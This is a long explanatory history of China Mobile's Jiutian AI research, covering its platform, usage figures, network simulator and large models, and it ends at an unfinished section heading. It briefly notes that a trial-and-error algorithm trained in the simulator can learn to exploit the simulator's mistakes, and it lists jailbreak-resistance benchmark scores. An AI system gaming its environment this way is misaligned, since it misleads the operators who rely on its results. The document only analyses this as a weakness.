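# China Mobile's AI research, from the Jiutian platform to the Jiutian institute

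## How AI research began at China Mobile, 2013 to 2019

China Mobile, the largest of China's state-owned telecom operators, calls its work in artificial intelligence Jiutian (九天, "nine heavens"). In the late 2010s it used the name for a platform of shared AI software and services. Since 2023 the name has also referred to a family of large models, which are AI systems that produce text. The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026) covers a recent one, Jiutian 35B. A research institute and a company are also named Jiutian. China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025) reports the company's inauguration in July 2025.

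In a company document, "the Jiutian team" could refer to people at any of these. China Mobile also applies the name retroactively to people who were working on AI years before the platform came out.

### The group and its research arm

"China Mobile" is also ambiguous. It is the trade name of both a state-owned parent and the listed company that the parent controls, according to *China Mobile Communications* by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks AI research by company. The state owns the parent, China Mobile Communications Group, through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). The listed company, China Mobile Limited, is incorporated in Hong Kong. The parent's stake in it was 72.72% at the end of 2019 and 68.80% at the end of 2025, according to China Mobile's *Annual Report 2019* and *Annual Report 2025*.

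China Mobile's parent company and its listed company are hard to separate in practice. Yang Jie chaired both in 2019. In its 2018 filing for American investors, China Mobile warned that the parent could nominate substantially all of the listed company's directors, and that the parent's interests might conflict with those of minority shareholders.

The businesses under the listed company do the work. Operating companies cover the 31 provinces, regions and municipalities of the mainland, and in 2019 there were also 18 named specialist companies. Those relevant here are Online Services (customer service), MIGU (digital content), the Design Institute (network planning), an information technology company, and software companies in Suzhou and Hangzhou.

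The China Mobile Research Institute, where the AI team began, is not among the 18 on the annual report's list. The job-listing site Jobui gives its full name as the research institute of "China Mobile Communications Co., Ltd.", which suggests it is a branch of the main operating company rather than a separate subsidiary. The job listing is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the annual report.

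The institute was not the only part of the group that did research. According to China Mobile's *Sustainability Report* for 2018, the company set up second-tier R&D institutes that year in ten specialist companies and directly affiliated units, as well as three industry research institutes in Xiong'an, Chengdu and Shanghai. An AI product from China Mobile in this period could therefore have come from any of these institutes.

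### Junlan Feng's team

The AI team's history starts in September 2013, when Junlan Feng, a speech-recognition researcher, joined China Mobile. According to her speaker profile for ONE Summit, an open-source networking conference, she earned a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2001, then worked for more than eleven years at AT&T Labs Research, the American phone company's laboratory. She left in January 2013 and spent a few months at IBM as an architect of its big-data work. At China Mobile she took charge of research and development in AI and big data.

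Feng's unit was the AI and Intelligent Operation R&D Center. It is unknown when China Mobile created the centre, but she was already its general manager in 2018, when she gave TelecomTV the interview *Dr Junlan Feng, Chief Scientist, China Mobile*. The centre seems to have belonged to the Research Institute, because Feng signed her 2019 slides with the institute's name and MWC Barcelona's profile of her deputy, *Di Jin*, also links him to the institute.

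As its name suggests, the centre was meant to develop AI methods and use them in running the operator. Jin's profile lists product implementation and standards work alongside research. In the 2018 interview, Feng said that AI would help run networks too complex for manual control, and that 5G, the generation of mobile networks then about to launch, would let AI applications reach more people at lower cost.

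In July 2025, when the Jiutian company opened, China Daily credited the Jiutian team with a "12-year track record in scaling AI applications". The team was nearly twelve years old by then, counting from September 2013. The official biography in MWC Barcelona's *Junlan Feng* also says she has led China Mobile's AI team since 2013, though it presumably relies on the same information from the company. But China Daily's description is generous, because the evidence of applications at scale comes much later.

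According to an account on BestHub, apparently a repost of a talk, the team began its network research in 2017 with intelligent positioning. In March 2018, the chairman's statement in China Mobile's *2017 Sustainability Report* still mentioned AI as one item in a list, after 5G, the Internet of Things, big data and cloud computing.

For the years before 2017, the evidence is mostly biography and patent counts. The patent counts, at least, are independent of the company's own publicity. By ETO's count, China Mobile's yearly AI patent filings doubled between 2016 and 2019, and it obtained 533 AI patents in that period. Filings for telecommunications uses grew faster, by 144%. The counts cover the whole group, so they show that AI work was growing somewhere in China Mobile, but not how much of it was Feng's.

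### The case for an operator's own AI

China Mobile gave its fullest early account of what it wanted from AI in *AI Use cases and Requirements for telecom network* (2018), an April presentation for the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms. Networks were becoming more complex as operators moved network functions from dedicated hardware into software and prepared to add 5G. China Mobile argued that operators would need automated decisions to manage resources and shifting traffic, and to keep costs down.

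China Mobile's case for developing its own AI, rather than buying it, was that an operator had its own problems to solve and owned the data. The presentation names four ingredients of AI development: data, algorithms, computing and scenarios, meaning places to apply the technology. China Mobile claimed an advantage in all of them except algorithms. It had network logs and recordings of customer-service calls to learn from, data centres, and many uses for AI in network operation, marketing and customer care. The argument is reasonable, but it shows that an operator is a good place to apply AI more than that it would be good at inventing it. The slide also leaves the scale of the advantage blank, with "X billion" users and "XXPB+" of data a day.

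Six use cases follow, all from the network or from complaints about it:

- predicting batches of complaints, and finding their cause, from signalling and traffic data
- transcribing complaint calls and sorting them by problem
- improving radio coverage
- spotting faults at base stations before they happen
- recommending settings for each cell
- identifying which app or service a stream of traffic belongs to

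The coverage system, ACOS, first picks out the cells with the worst problems and suggests in general terms what is wrong. An engineer can then try different values for an antenna's power, direction and tilt, and a deep-learning model predicts how each change would affect coverage. The system was meant to replace slow manual work on site, and China Mobile said some provinces were already using it.

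The traffic-identification system is the only one with performance figures. Engineers had been writing the recognition rules by hand, and 200 categories took one person 40 days. The machine-learning system took four days on one server to do the same number. It covered more than 600 categories at about 90% accuracy and could handle encrypted traffic. It had passed a joint test with the existing inspection system, but the first field trial, in Zhejiang, was not due until the end of that month. China Mobile summed up AI in telecoms as "still in its infancy".

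The presentation also outlines a common "AI Platform", with computing and labelled data at the bottom, followed by deep-learning tools, shared abilities such as speech and image recognition, and applications at the top. This resembles China Mobile's later Jiutian platform, but the name does not appear in the 2018 slides.

On 6 July 2018 Nokia announced a memorandum of understanding with China Mobile for a joint AI and 5G laboratory in Hangzhou (Nokia, 2018). The laboratory would work on the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations, starting with predicting traffic and allocating radio resources to match it. China Mobile would choose the scenarios, define the requirements and the solution, and lead work to standardise open interfaces. Nokia would build the demonstration system and verify the solutions, using its own equipment and AI middleware.

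The split follows the April presentation quite closely, with the operator bringing the problems and the supplier bringing much of the technology. Yuhong Huang, deputy general manager of the Research Institute, spoke for China Mobile in the announcement and linked the laboratory to the O-RAN Alliance, a new industry group for open radio networks. The memorandum is a statement of intent, so it is evidence of what the institute wanted to work on but doesn't show that it had built anything.

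### What Feng reported in June 2019

A year later, Feng described AI as already widely used. In *China Mobile explains how AI will add intelligence to its business*, Daniels (2019) reported that China Mobile had deployed it in more than 100 scenarios. One was a customer-care agent that saved staff from searching over 20 databases to resolve a problem. TelecomTV summarised the strategy as "value driven", with the network as first priority, ahead of marketing, customer care and security, and internal management.

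Feng gave much more detail in the slides she presented that month at a seminar in Shanghai. According to the industry body GSMA, the other speakers included people from China Telecom, China Unicom and Huawei. Her slides, *通信网络智能化之路* ("The road to intelligent communication networks"; Feng, 2019), listed ten applications, each with a headline figure and the units behind it.

| Application | Figure given | Units named |
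|---|---|---|
| Network self-service bot | Complaint handling 20 times more efficient | Research Institute, Jiangsu company |
| ACOS coverage optimisation | Coverage of the selected problem cells up 6% | Design Institute |
| Voice-quality assessment for 4G calls | Analysis cost down 83% | Network department, Research Institute, Zhejiang company |
| "Yiwa" customer-service bot | Over 210 million interactions in the peak month | Online Services, Research Institute |
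| Anti-fraud system | Over 14 million scam calls blocked a month | Information security centre |
| Automatic video editing | Editing 130 times more efficient | MIGU |
| Smart marketing | Revenue per user up 7.5% on the previous period | Marketing department, Research Institute |
| Smart auditing | 24 audit points in contracts, bills and similar documents | IT company, Suzhou and Hangzhou companies |
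| Smart internal checking | Could save over 100 million a year (no currency given) | IT company, Guangdong company, Research Institute |
| Home-broadband installation checks | Labour needed down 95% | Network department, Hangzhou company |

The Research Institute is named on five of the ten lines, always with at least one partner. It seems to have been a central laboratory that worked with the units that had the customers and the data, while other parts of the group built AI products without it. The institute is not named for the anti-fraud system or the video editor, which have two of the most striking figures.

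These are all company figures, and Feng gave no baseline or method for any of them. The 83% saving, for example, can't be assessed without knowing how the analysis was done before and what it cost. Some of the claims can be compared with other documents. The Yiwa figure is plausible because China Mobile had 950 million mobile customers at the end of 2019, so 210 million interactions is about one for every four or five customers in the busiest month, and a single conversation may count as several. China Mobile had called Yiwa the world's biggest intelligent customer service system, without giving a number. The same report describes MIGU's editor cutting clips of shots and fouls from live matches during the 2018 football World Cup, so the product was real, though the "130 times" figure remains unverified.

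The figure of 14 million blocked scam calls a month, which would be about 168 million a year, is harder to check. China Mobile reported identifying 11.9 million fraud incidents in 2018. In its sustainability report for 2019, it instead counted targeted fraud incidents in which it had successfully intervened, giving more than 1.23 million for 2018 and more than 23.2 million for 2019. These figures could all be correct, since they measure different things and one fraudster can make thousands of calls. But they don't confirm each other, and I would not use any of them to measure how well the AI worked.

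Nothing in the slides' text attributes these applications to Jiutian. The later biography from MWC Barcelona traces the "Jiutian" portfolio to Feng's work since 2013. That may be a fair account of the portfolio's origins, but it does not establish that any of the ten applications ran on the Jiutian platform.

Feng herself was not very impressed with progress in combining telecom networks and AI. Her slide on the state of the field had two headings, "Talk a Lot" and "Deliver little". She put concepts and possible future applications under the first, including "AI for 5G" and "5G for AI", which she had promoted the year before. Under the second, she listed demos, small trials, research prototypes and applications "deployed in a limited scale".

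This is compatible with her list of ten, because the verdict was about networks and the two largest volumes in the list come from customer service and fraud prevention. She gives the entries closest to the network as percentages and multiples, without saying how much of the network they covered.

She also had a technical explanation for part of the gap. Her "top challenge" was "Can we represent our Network in Math?" Machine learning works best on data with a clear form, such as the grid of pixels in an image or the sequence of sounds in speech. A mobile network looks like a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, but she thought its nodes and links were far too complex to write down that way, and it was unclear how to sense the network's state. Her other, more practical questions were how much data and how many models operators could share, how a company should organise itself around an intelligent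 network, and whether AI could make the network simpler.

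## The Jiutian platform: what it was and how it grew

China Mobile released the Jiutian platform in 2019. The earliest known official use of the name is a line in the company's *Infinite Future Sustainability Report* (2020), which covers 2019. China Mobile wrote there that it had "officially released the first self-developed AI platform (JIUTIAN) in China". The platform had 42 AI capabilities, some developed in-house and some from outside. The English wording could mean the first such platform in the country or only the company's first, and the second is more plausible.

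The line gives no day or month. China Mobile's *Annual Report 2018* does not list Jiutian among the milestones for July to December 2018, and the name does not appear in the text of Feng's June 2019 slides. The release therefore most likely came in the second half of 2019, though a name missing from a slide deck is weak evidence. The team may have used the name internally before then. The date when outside customers could first use the platform is also unknown.

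In its report for 2021, China Mobile called the platform "Jiutian Lanyue". This matches a phrase in a 1965 poem by Mao Zedong about climbing to the ninth heaven to clasp the moon, so the name may come from the poem.

### The layers of the platform

An AI platform is a shared set of computers, software tools and finished AI services. Without one, each team in a large company has to find its own processors, build its own models and keep them running. China Mobile counts what its platform offers in "capabilities". A capability is roughly a trained model packaged so that other programs can use it. For example, a program might send in a recording and get back a transcript.

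DataFunSummit's *MLOps Implementation in Network Intelligence* gives the fullest description of the platform. It is an undated English summary of a talk by Liang Xiaoyang, who headed Jiutian's network platform. The summary looks machine-made, so its details may be unreliable. By the time of the talk, Jiutian had grown into eight platform products.

The bottom layer consists of the data centre's machines, storage and processors, which software divides among many jobs. The Jiutian Deep Learning Platform gives developers the tools to build and train models on this hardware. The Jiutian AI Capability Platform offers finished, general-purpose services. China Mobile had put speech and image recognition at this level in its 2018 outline of an AI platform. Other products build on these two platforms to serve a particular field, such as education, television recommendations or the network itself.

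Liang credited the Jiutian team with more than 300 core capabilities and more than 40 large applications, serving "billions of users". China Mobile had 957 million mobile customers at the end of 2021, so "billions" either includes people counted more than once or is a mistranslation.

The network had been China Mobile's first priority for AI in 2019, but only a little over 20 of the capabilities belonged to the network platform. That platform covered positioning, faults, optimisation, scheduling and knowledge graphs. The count suggests that most of what the team packaged was for other uses, though it is a poor measure of effort.

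### From a province's data to a working service

A provincial company that wanted early warning of faults at its base stations could start with the platform's capability store, where one region can subscribe to a service that another has developed. If nothing there suited them, its engineers would collect equipment records through the data service and label the ones that came before a fault. A developer would then write and train a model in a browser-based editor, test it, and package it as a capability.

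The central node registers the new capability, but the service runs on computers in the province. China Mobile calls this arrangement "1+31", for one centre and 31 provinces, and chose it because the provinces have different infrastructure and data-security needs. The province's maintenance software gets an access token from the local gateway, sends current readings and receives a prediction.

After that, the platform logs inputs and outputs. The monitoring tool whylogs compares them statistically to detect drift, which occurs when new data no longer looks like the data the model learned from. Engineers combine the logs with user feedback, label new examples and retrain the model. Some of this is still manual. If demand jumps, the gateway limits the traffic and raises an alert, and an engineer then adds capacity.

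DataFunSummit's account describes several difficulties. Development took more than three months, partly because specialists in algorithms, software and operations each knew only their own part. Models at the centre and in the provinces got out of sync. A model from one province also might not work in another, which weakens the case for the capability store. If every province has to retrain models, the store mostly provides a starting point. One remedy was to keep trained models in shared storage, apart from the code that runs them, so that engineers could reuse or replace them without stopping the service.

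The platform's components also show that it was only partly "self-developed". It uses widely available software such as Kubernetes, MySQL and Redis, and the team used Nvidia's Triton to publish models before writing a lighter packaging tool of its own. China Mobile contributed the assembly, the packaging and the models.

The network platform was piloted in Zhejiang in 2020 and entered commercial use in 2021. By the time of the talk, it supported all 31 provinces. In *Input to AI TF Discussion*, Deng (2023) described China Mobile's intelligent network operation as the world's first large-scale practice of its kind on a production network. Feng had summed up the field in 2019 as "Deliver little", so this would be a big change in four years. But having a platform in every province does not show how much of each network depends on it.

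### How much it grew

Jiutian is the AI part of China Mobile's "middle platform", a shared layer of business, data and technology services between the company's basic systems and its products. China Mobile published figures every year, but most are not for Jiutian, and from 2021 the largest ones cover the whole middle platform.

| Year | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 42 capabilities | Jiutian, including AI from outside suppliers |
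| 2020 | Over 800 billion requests and 300,000 applications | Eight open platforms for small firms and individual innovators |
| 2021 | 325 capabilities, over 8.1 billion requests a month | The whole middle platform |
| 2022 | 889 capabilities, 164.88 billion calls, RMB 3.8 billion saved | The whole middle platform |
| 2022 | Value of over RMB 3.9 billion | Jiutian |
| 2022 | 287 AI capabilities | China Mobile's AI, without naming Jiutian |

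In the closest like-for-like comparison, Jiutian's AI capabilities grew about sevenfold, from 42 to the 287 that China Mobile gave in the Chinese version of its 2022 report. Liang's figure of more than 300 fits that series. The 21-fold increase in the table, from 42 to 889 in three years, is a less comparable measure. A speech recogniser and a model that suggests one antenna setting may each count as one capability, so the sevenfold figure measures the length of the catalogue rather than its use.

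Usage is harder to track because China Mobile did not specify whether the 164.88 billion calls were for 2022 alone or for all years to date. If they were for 2022 alone, the middle platform handled about 13.7 billion calls a month, roughly 70% more than the monthly average the company reported a year earlier. There is no separate figure for AI calls.

China Mobile reported over 800 billion requests and over 300,000 applications by the end of 2020, for platforms in fields such as telecoms, the Internet of Things and digital content. Two years later, the company gave the same two totals for eight open capability platforms. Both reports could be true, since the totals are cumulative and stated as minimums, but the company probably carried the old numbers forward.

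Jiutian's financial value is also unclear. China Mobile put the value of using Jiutian at scale above RMB 3.9 billion, but said the whole middle platform, which includes Jiutian, had cut internal costs by RMB 3.8 billion. Jiutian can't have saved more than the whole platform over the same period, so its "value" must include something other than savings or cover more years. The middle platform also saved 4.83 million person-days of work. The cost savings come to about RMB 786 per person-day, which looks like a labour cost, so the company may have calculated them by pricing the time it thought it had saved. The RMB 3.9 billion attributed to Jiutian is less than half a percent of China Mobile's 2021 revenue of RMB 848.3 billion.

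### Approval as a national open platform

China Mobile also won approval, probably in 2022, to build a "National Open Innovation Platform for Smart Network New Generation Artificial Intelligence", where "smart network" means AI for telecom networks. The company's undated list of milestones places the approval between the 2022 launch of CFITI, a test network for linking computing centres, and an internet-standards milestone that its *Annual Report 2023* dates to March 2023. Its report for 2022 already lists a national AI open innovation platform among the facilities it was building.

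The milestone names neither the body that gave the approval nor any conditions. China's Ministry of Science and Technology has run the national programme for such platforms since 2017, with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek as the first members, and it is presumably the source of this approval as well. What China Mobile had to open in return is unknown. (The platform is also distinct from the Huanxin community, which China Daily called a national open innovation platform when it opened in 2025.)

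China Mobile reported that 497 of the middle platform's 889 capabilities were publicly available at the end of 2022, though it did not list the AI ones separately. A simulator that its researchers built to supply data to "the Open Innovation Platform", probably the national one, is a better example of what the company opened.

### A simulated network for outsiders

Outside researchers who want to improve mobile networks with AI usually have no network to test their ideas on, and operators have good reason not to let untested algorithms adjust antennas that customers depend on. *Design of JiuTian Intelligent Network Simulation Platform* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2023), written by nine researchers at the China Mobile Research Institute, describes a simulated network for testing such ideas.

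The platform has four kinds of basic simulator:

- User behaviour: generative models invent people's daily movements, as sequences of latitude and longitude, and the data traffic their phones produce.
- Large-scale signal: from an antenna's position, height, power, direction and tilt, and from the terrain, the simulator works out signal strength and quality at each place.
- Radio channel: this adds the rapid fading that occurs when waves bounce off or bend around objects and reach the phone by several paths.
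- Base stations and phones: these follow the steps of a real connection, such as joining a cell, moving to another one and sharing out radio resources, and produce figures for load and speed.

The platform joins these into three larger simulators. One runs the full exchange between moving users and base stations, and another leaves out most of that exchange to calculate coverage faster. The third models a single radio link in detail. *Emulators in JINSP* (2023) lists the same three and describes plans for more.

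A user's algorithm sends settings to the simulator, receives the resulting network measurements, then changes the settings and tries again. This loop suits reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. Zhao and colleagues contrasted their platform, where users train models online, with toolkits such as OpenAI's Gym, which developers download and run on their own machines.

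China Mobile also set users ready-made tasks. These were meant especially for algorithm developers with no background in telecoms, according to *Implement services for business scenarios by combining basic emulators* (Zhao and Zhang, 2023).

In the antenna task, each 5G cell has eight sub-beams, each with a direction, tilt, width and height, which makes up to 32 settings per cell. Every five minutes, the algorithm has to choose settings for all the cells in an area to get the best combination of signal strength, signal quality, connected users, traffic and speed. The weights on these measures are adjustable, so a user who cares only about signal can turn the task into a pure coverage problem. China Mobile's ACOS system handled a similar problem in 2018, but an engineer tried out the values.

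The other task is compressing the feedback that phones send to base stations. A base station with hundreds of antennas can aim its signal well only if it knows the state of the channel to each phone. The phone measures this and reports back, but a full report uses up radio capacity. Users train a model to compress the report on the phone and rebuild it at the base station. Using fewer bits saves capacity but makes the rebuilt report less accurate, so the aim is the highest accuracy for a given number of bits.

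The simulator is a real service with well-defined problems, and it partly answers a question Feng raised in 2019 about how much the industry could share. Her slide listed data, models, environments, problem abstractions and algorithms. The simulator lets China Mobile share an environment and a set of problems without sharing customers' records.

The main gap is validation, as Zhao and colleagues reported no comparison between the simulator's output and measurements from a live network, and no results from either task. A trial-and-error algorithm can learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes, so settings that score well in simulation could do badly on real antennas. Zhao and colleagues also did not say how many outside users there were, and they listed open programming interfaces as a future feature.

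### What "systematic AI" meant

In its 2022 report, China Mobile named "systematic AI" (体系化人工智能) as an original research direction, alongside 5G and the next generation of mobile networks. The company claimed to have proposed a "theoretical architecture" for systematic AI, but its summary of the year's research does not define the term or describe the architecture.

Feng had used the word earlier, on a 2019 slide that read "Can the efforts be Systematic?" The slide set out several scales for AI in networks: from easy to hard, from the radio network to the core, from planning to optimisation, and from sensing data to making predictions. She seems to have wanted to map the whole field so that operators could stop taking on projects one at a time. It is unknown whether the later term grew out of this slide.

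By the time of Liang's talk, Jiutian had become the "Systematic AI Core Engine". The features in DataFunSummit's account that best fit that title are tools for chaining capabilities into an application, common monitoring, and a scheduler that estimates how much processing and memory an algorithm needs and finds a machine with room for it. These features make the platform more than a catalogue, but they are engineering for combining existing models.

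A theory of systematic AI would have to add something that the parts don't provide, such as a way to predict how errors in a speech recogniser affect the complaint classifier that uses its transcripts, or a way to train the two together to improve the whole chain. China Mobile reported no such result in 2022, and on this evidence the term described a way of organising AI work more than a new kind of AI.

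## The turn to large models, 2023 to 2026

Until 2023, the Jiutian platform was mostly a catalogue of models that each did one job. Developers train a large language model once, at great expense, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and then adapt it with sample instructions and answers. The same model can then sort complaints, summarise contracts and answer billing questions without a separate training run for each.

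China Mobile's 2018 case for developing its own AI rested on the data that an operator owns. The shift to large models weakened that case, because a general model learns mostly from web pages, books and code, which competitors can collect too. China Mobile still had plenty of computing power, and its partners in other state-owned industries had specialist documents and uses for a model. The Jiutian models rely heavily on those industries. Outsiders can also compare Jiutian with its rivals far more easily than before, because general models are scored on public tests.

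### The models of 2023

China Mobile started with models for particular industries, announcing one for government services and another for customer service in July 2023. The general model followed on 12 October, at the company's partner conference. Sina Technology (2023) reported that Zhuang Shuxin, secretary general of SASAC, and China Mobile's chairman, Yang Jie, took part in the launch. The company called the general model a "base" model, meaning one that others can build on.

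According to Global Times' *China Mobile unveils ‘Jiutian’ generative AI model, achieving self-reliance in key technologies* (2023), Jiutian was trained on over 2 trillion tokens, which gave it specialist knowledge of eight industries, including telecoms, energy, steel and transport. The shipping group COSCO and China Railway Construction reportedly supported the model. China Mobile planned to work with a few industry leaders first and open it to all companies later.

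The self-reliance claim in the headline came from the Chinese news site Thepaper. It reported that China Mobile's team had developed the model's structure and configuration independently and had mastered core technologies such as data preparation and pre-training, the main phase of learning from text. By this account, the team trained its own model instead of adapting someone else's, but the ideas weren't necessarily new. Sina Technology reported that the design drew on leading models from around the world. Neither report names the chips the team used, although US export controls make chips the hardest part of self-reliance for a Chinese developer.

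### Two filings with the regulator

China Mobile also claims that Jiutian was the first model from a central state-owned enterprise to complete two filings with the Cyberspace Administration of China, one for generative AI services offered to the public and one for "deep synthesis" algorithms, which generate or alter text, images, sound or video. The dates of both filings are unknown, but the generative AI filing can't be earlier than August 2023, when the rules on those services took effect.

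Being first among central enterprises is a fairly narrow distinction. Global Times counted 11 Chinese models with approval for public release by the end of August 2023, before China Mobile unveiled its own. Many more state-owned companies have since developed models. Sina's comparison of four state-owned companies' models, *中国移动九天、中国电信星辰、中国联通元景、中国电科观澜，谁撑得起“央企AI国家队”的金字招牌？* (2026), counts 66 large models at more than 30 central enterprises.

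For the service filing, a provider assesses whether its training data, its model's answers and its safeguards meet security requirements. The national guidance sorts the risks into five groups: violations of Chinese values, discrimination, commercial illegality, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability. For the algorithm filing, a provider describes what its algorithm does and how it works, and submits a self-assessment. Completing both shows that the regulator accepted the company's account of its controls. Press reports have called the filings "certification", which is too strong, because they don't rank the model's abilities, confirm the self-reliance claim, or show that the model is accurate enough to help run a network.

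### JIUTIAN-139MoE

The first Jiutian model with a detailed public description is JIUTIAN-139MoE. The freelancing site Proginn reproduces JIUTIAN's model card without a date, but the card cites work from 2024, so it was written that year or later. The model has 38.8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, so the 139 in its name is not its size and probably refers to one of China Mobile's phone-number prefixes.

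"MoE" stands for mixture of experts. In each layer of an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same large block of calculations, called a feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model has several of these blocks, called experts, and a small router that selects which of them process each token. JIUTIAN-139MoE uses 13 billion of its 38.8 billion parameters for each token, so it needs roughly as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model but must keep all its parameters in memory.

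The team built it from an ordinary model that it had already trained. In each layer, it copied the old feed-forward network into one of two large "twin" experts, and made the other experts by randomly dividing up that same network. The router started from random values. This preserved what the first model had learned and saved much of the cost of starting again. (The card describes two twins and six small experts but lists seven in its configuration table, perhaps because it counts the twins as one.)

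The architecture is otherwise close to Meta's LLaMA, according to the card. It has 40 layers, 40 attention heads and a layer width of 5,120, the same as Llama 2 13B. If the 2023 model had a similar design, its "independently developed" structure was a modest variation on a public one.

The card makes a stronger claim about hardware, that China Mobile can train on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) and of neural processing units (NPUs), which are chips made specifically for AI, and can switch between two different clusters without loss. Switching is difficult because different chips need different software and round numbers differently, which can disrupt a training run already in progress. It would be valuable to China Mobile, which can't rely on buying Nvidia's best chips. But the card gives no measurements of a switch, and the only hardware figure it gives is 896 GPUs. It is unknown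 how much of the 5-trillion-token training ran on NPUs.

China Mobile tested the chat version on ten industries, with 200 multiple-choice questions for each. It scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat in seven, though by only one percentage point, or two questions, in finance and energy. Qwen scored higher in electric power, steel and telecommunications, where it got 71.5% against 67%. On China Mobile's own safety tests, JIUTIAN-139MoE had the best scores for Chinese values and discrimination but only 73 for reliability, against 96.5 for Qwen.

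The model card lists Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use without permission, alongside a "community" agreement that requires commercial users to apply by email. If China Mobile approves, it grants a licence that it can later revoke. The card includes no explanation of how the two fit together. It also prohibits using the model in internet services that have not gone through a safety review and filing.

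### Smaller open models

In 2025 the team released several smaller models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. The main ones have 8 billion parameters each:

- **JT-Math**, 26 July 2025: a model for mathematical reasoning, described in *JT-Math* (2025). Hugging Face's *JT-Math-8B-Base* says that the team made the base version by training JT-Coder on another 210 billion tokens.
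- **JT-Coder**, about August 2025: a programming model, which also comes in a 1.5-billion-parameter size. The August date is an estimate for the upload of JiuTian's *JT-Coder-8B-Instruct*. The base model must be older, since JT-Math builds on it.
- **JT-DA**, date unknown: Opper's *China Mobile* lists it among the open models. It is probably the one for structured data, such as tables.

JT-Math and JT-Coder both use the Apache 2.0 licence. The JT-Coder team argued that data quality matters more than quantity. JiuTian's *JT-Coder-8B-Base* claims that the model beat several others of similar size with 1.6 trillion training tokens, about a quarter of what they used. The team next applied the same idea to safety.

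### JT-Safe: giving each document a context

In *JT-Safe*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2025) argued that developers try to fix unsafe and false answers too late, after a model has been trained on its main body of text. They cited an OpenAI analysis of why models make things up, according to which a model will be unsure of roughly a fifth of birthdays if a fifth of those in its training data appear only once. Because filtering can't remove every error from trillions of tokens, they proposed adding more information to the training data about where each document came from, and called the result "data with world context".

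They tried this on a 35-billion-parameter model designed to be compatible with Huawei's Ascend 910B chip. The team trained it on 6.2 trillion tokens in total, compared with the 15 to 40 trillion it thought typical of leading models, and put the labelled data into a middle stage of 1.5 trillion tokens. About nine-tenths of the model's vocabulary came from Qwen. On safety and trustworthiness tests, the model beat a Qwen model of similar size by an average of 1.79%, a small margin for a major change to the data.

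*JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, May 2026) presents a fuller version of the method and is the best recent guide to the team's research. It describes training in four steps.

**Labelling.** The 2025 labels mostly covered metadata, such as a document's date, author, source and subject. The new labels have three layers. The factual layer records names, times, places, subject and source. The logical layer marks causes, sequences, conditions and chains of reasoning. The cognitive layer gives the document's purpose, intended readers and the values it expresses. For a news item saying that the president announced a policy yesterday, the factual labels could supply the country and date, the logical labels could link the policy to its cause, and the cognitive labels could mark the item as news for a general audience. The team also breaks some long documents into "knowledge points". It gives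 no error rate for the labels, though a wrong date or misjudged source would mislead the model by appearing authoritative.

**Training on the text but not the labels.** The labels go in front of the document, between special markers. Normally a model has to predict every token and adjusts its parameters according to a "loss", which measures how badly it did. Here the label tokens do not count. If *m* is the set of labels and *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the tokens of the document, the training loss is

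−Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | *m*, *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁),

with the sum running over the document's tokens only. The model can use the labels to predict the text, but gets no credit for learning to write labels.

Developers usually shrink the training steps over time so that the model settles, but this means deciding in advance how long training will last, and adding data later can disrupt the schedule. For JT-Safe-V2, the team kept the step size high after a short warm-up and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. It then averaged the parameters of several checkpoints, tried different weightings, and kept the average that did best on validation tests. Large steps keep a model moving around a good solution, and averaging cancels some of that movement. The chosen average became the starting point for the next stage.

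Users don't attach labels to their questions, and the team found that the model often failed to use its contextual knowledge when a question was short. The team therefore fine-tuned the model with a prefix that asks for careful and safe answers, and supplies a similar prefix by default when people use the model. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards answers that are accurate, safe, helpful and properly formatted. The system checks accuracy against evidence from the training data and trusted websites.

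### How well JT-Safe-V2 did

Feng and colleagues compared the model with three Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.2. These are eight of the 21 safety results they list, where higher is better:

| Test | What it covers | JT-Safe-V2-35B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.5-35B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CValues | Chinese values | 100.00 | 99.75 | 99.94 | 99.96 | 99.86 |
| Sweeval | Swearing | 95.85 | 64.26 | 92.51 | 92.63 | 80.53 |
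| AgentHarm | Harmful tasks for agents | 94.69 | 92.77 | 94.62 | 84.23 | 90.00 |
| StrongReject | Attempts to bypass safeguards | 99.79 | 90.64 | 97.58 | 99.01 | 88.13 |
| Jbdistill | Attempts to bypass safeguards | 96.24 | 78.42 | 91.15 | 97.06 | 84.89 |
| ChineseSafetyQA | Safety knowledge | 97.76 | 81.33 | 87.06 | 85.77 | 88.73 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 81.57 | 73.41 | 81.88 | 79.90 | 79.68 |
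| RagTruth | Faithfulness to supplied documents | 92.17 | 89.04 | 92.09 | 69.61 | 93.92 |

JT-Safe-V2 came first outright on ten of the 21 tests and tied for first on two others. This is a strong result for a 35-billion-parameter model tested against the much larger Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2. But on many of the tests every model scored above 97, so the ranking there means little. Its clearest win was on ChineseSafetyQA, by nine points. The paper's text describes the model as leading on TruthfulQA, but its table shows Qwen3-235B slightly ahead.

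The capability results are harder to interpret. JT-Safe-V2 won 19 of 25 comparisons with what Feng and colleagues call the state of the art at equivalent size, but they don't say which model produced each rival score. Some of those scores are suspiciously low. On GaokaoBench, a set of Chinese university entrance questions, the rival score is 27.76, against 92.28 for JT-Safe-V2. Yet the card for JIUTIAN-139MoE lists a score of 76.5 for the much older Qwen-14B-Chat on a test of the same name. Different test set-ups could explain part of the gap, but a leading model that scores 28 has more likely failed to give its answers in the expected format.

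Some of the other wins look sounder, such as 97.2 to 95.8 on the MATH500 mathematics test. The team designed the model partly for companies' agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, but its results on agent tests are mixed. It did much better than its rival on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service (70.0 to 48.1), and much worse on GAIA-text (63.1 to 84.5) and SEAL (32.1 to 57.4).

### Whether the labels made the difference

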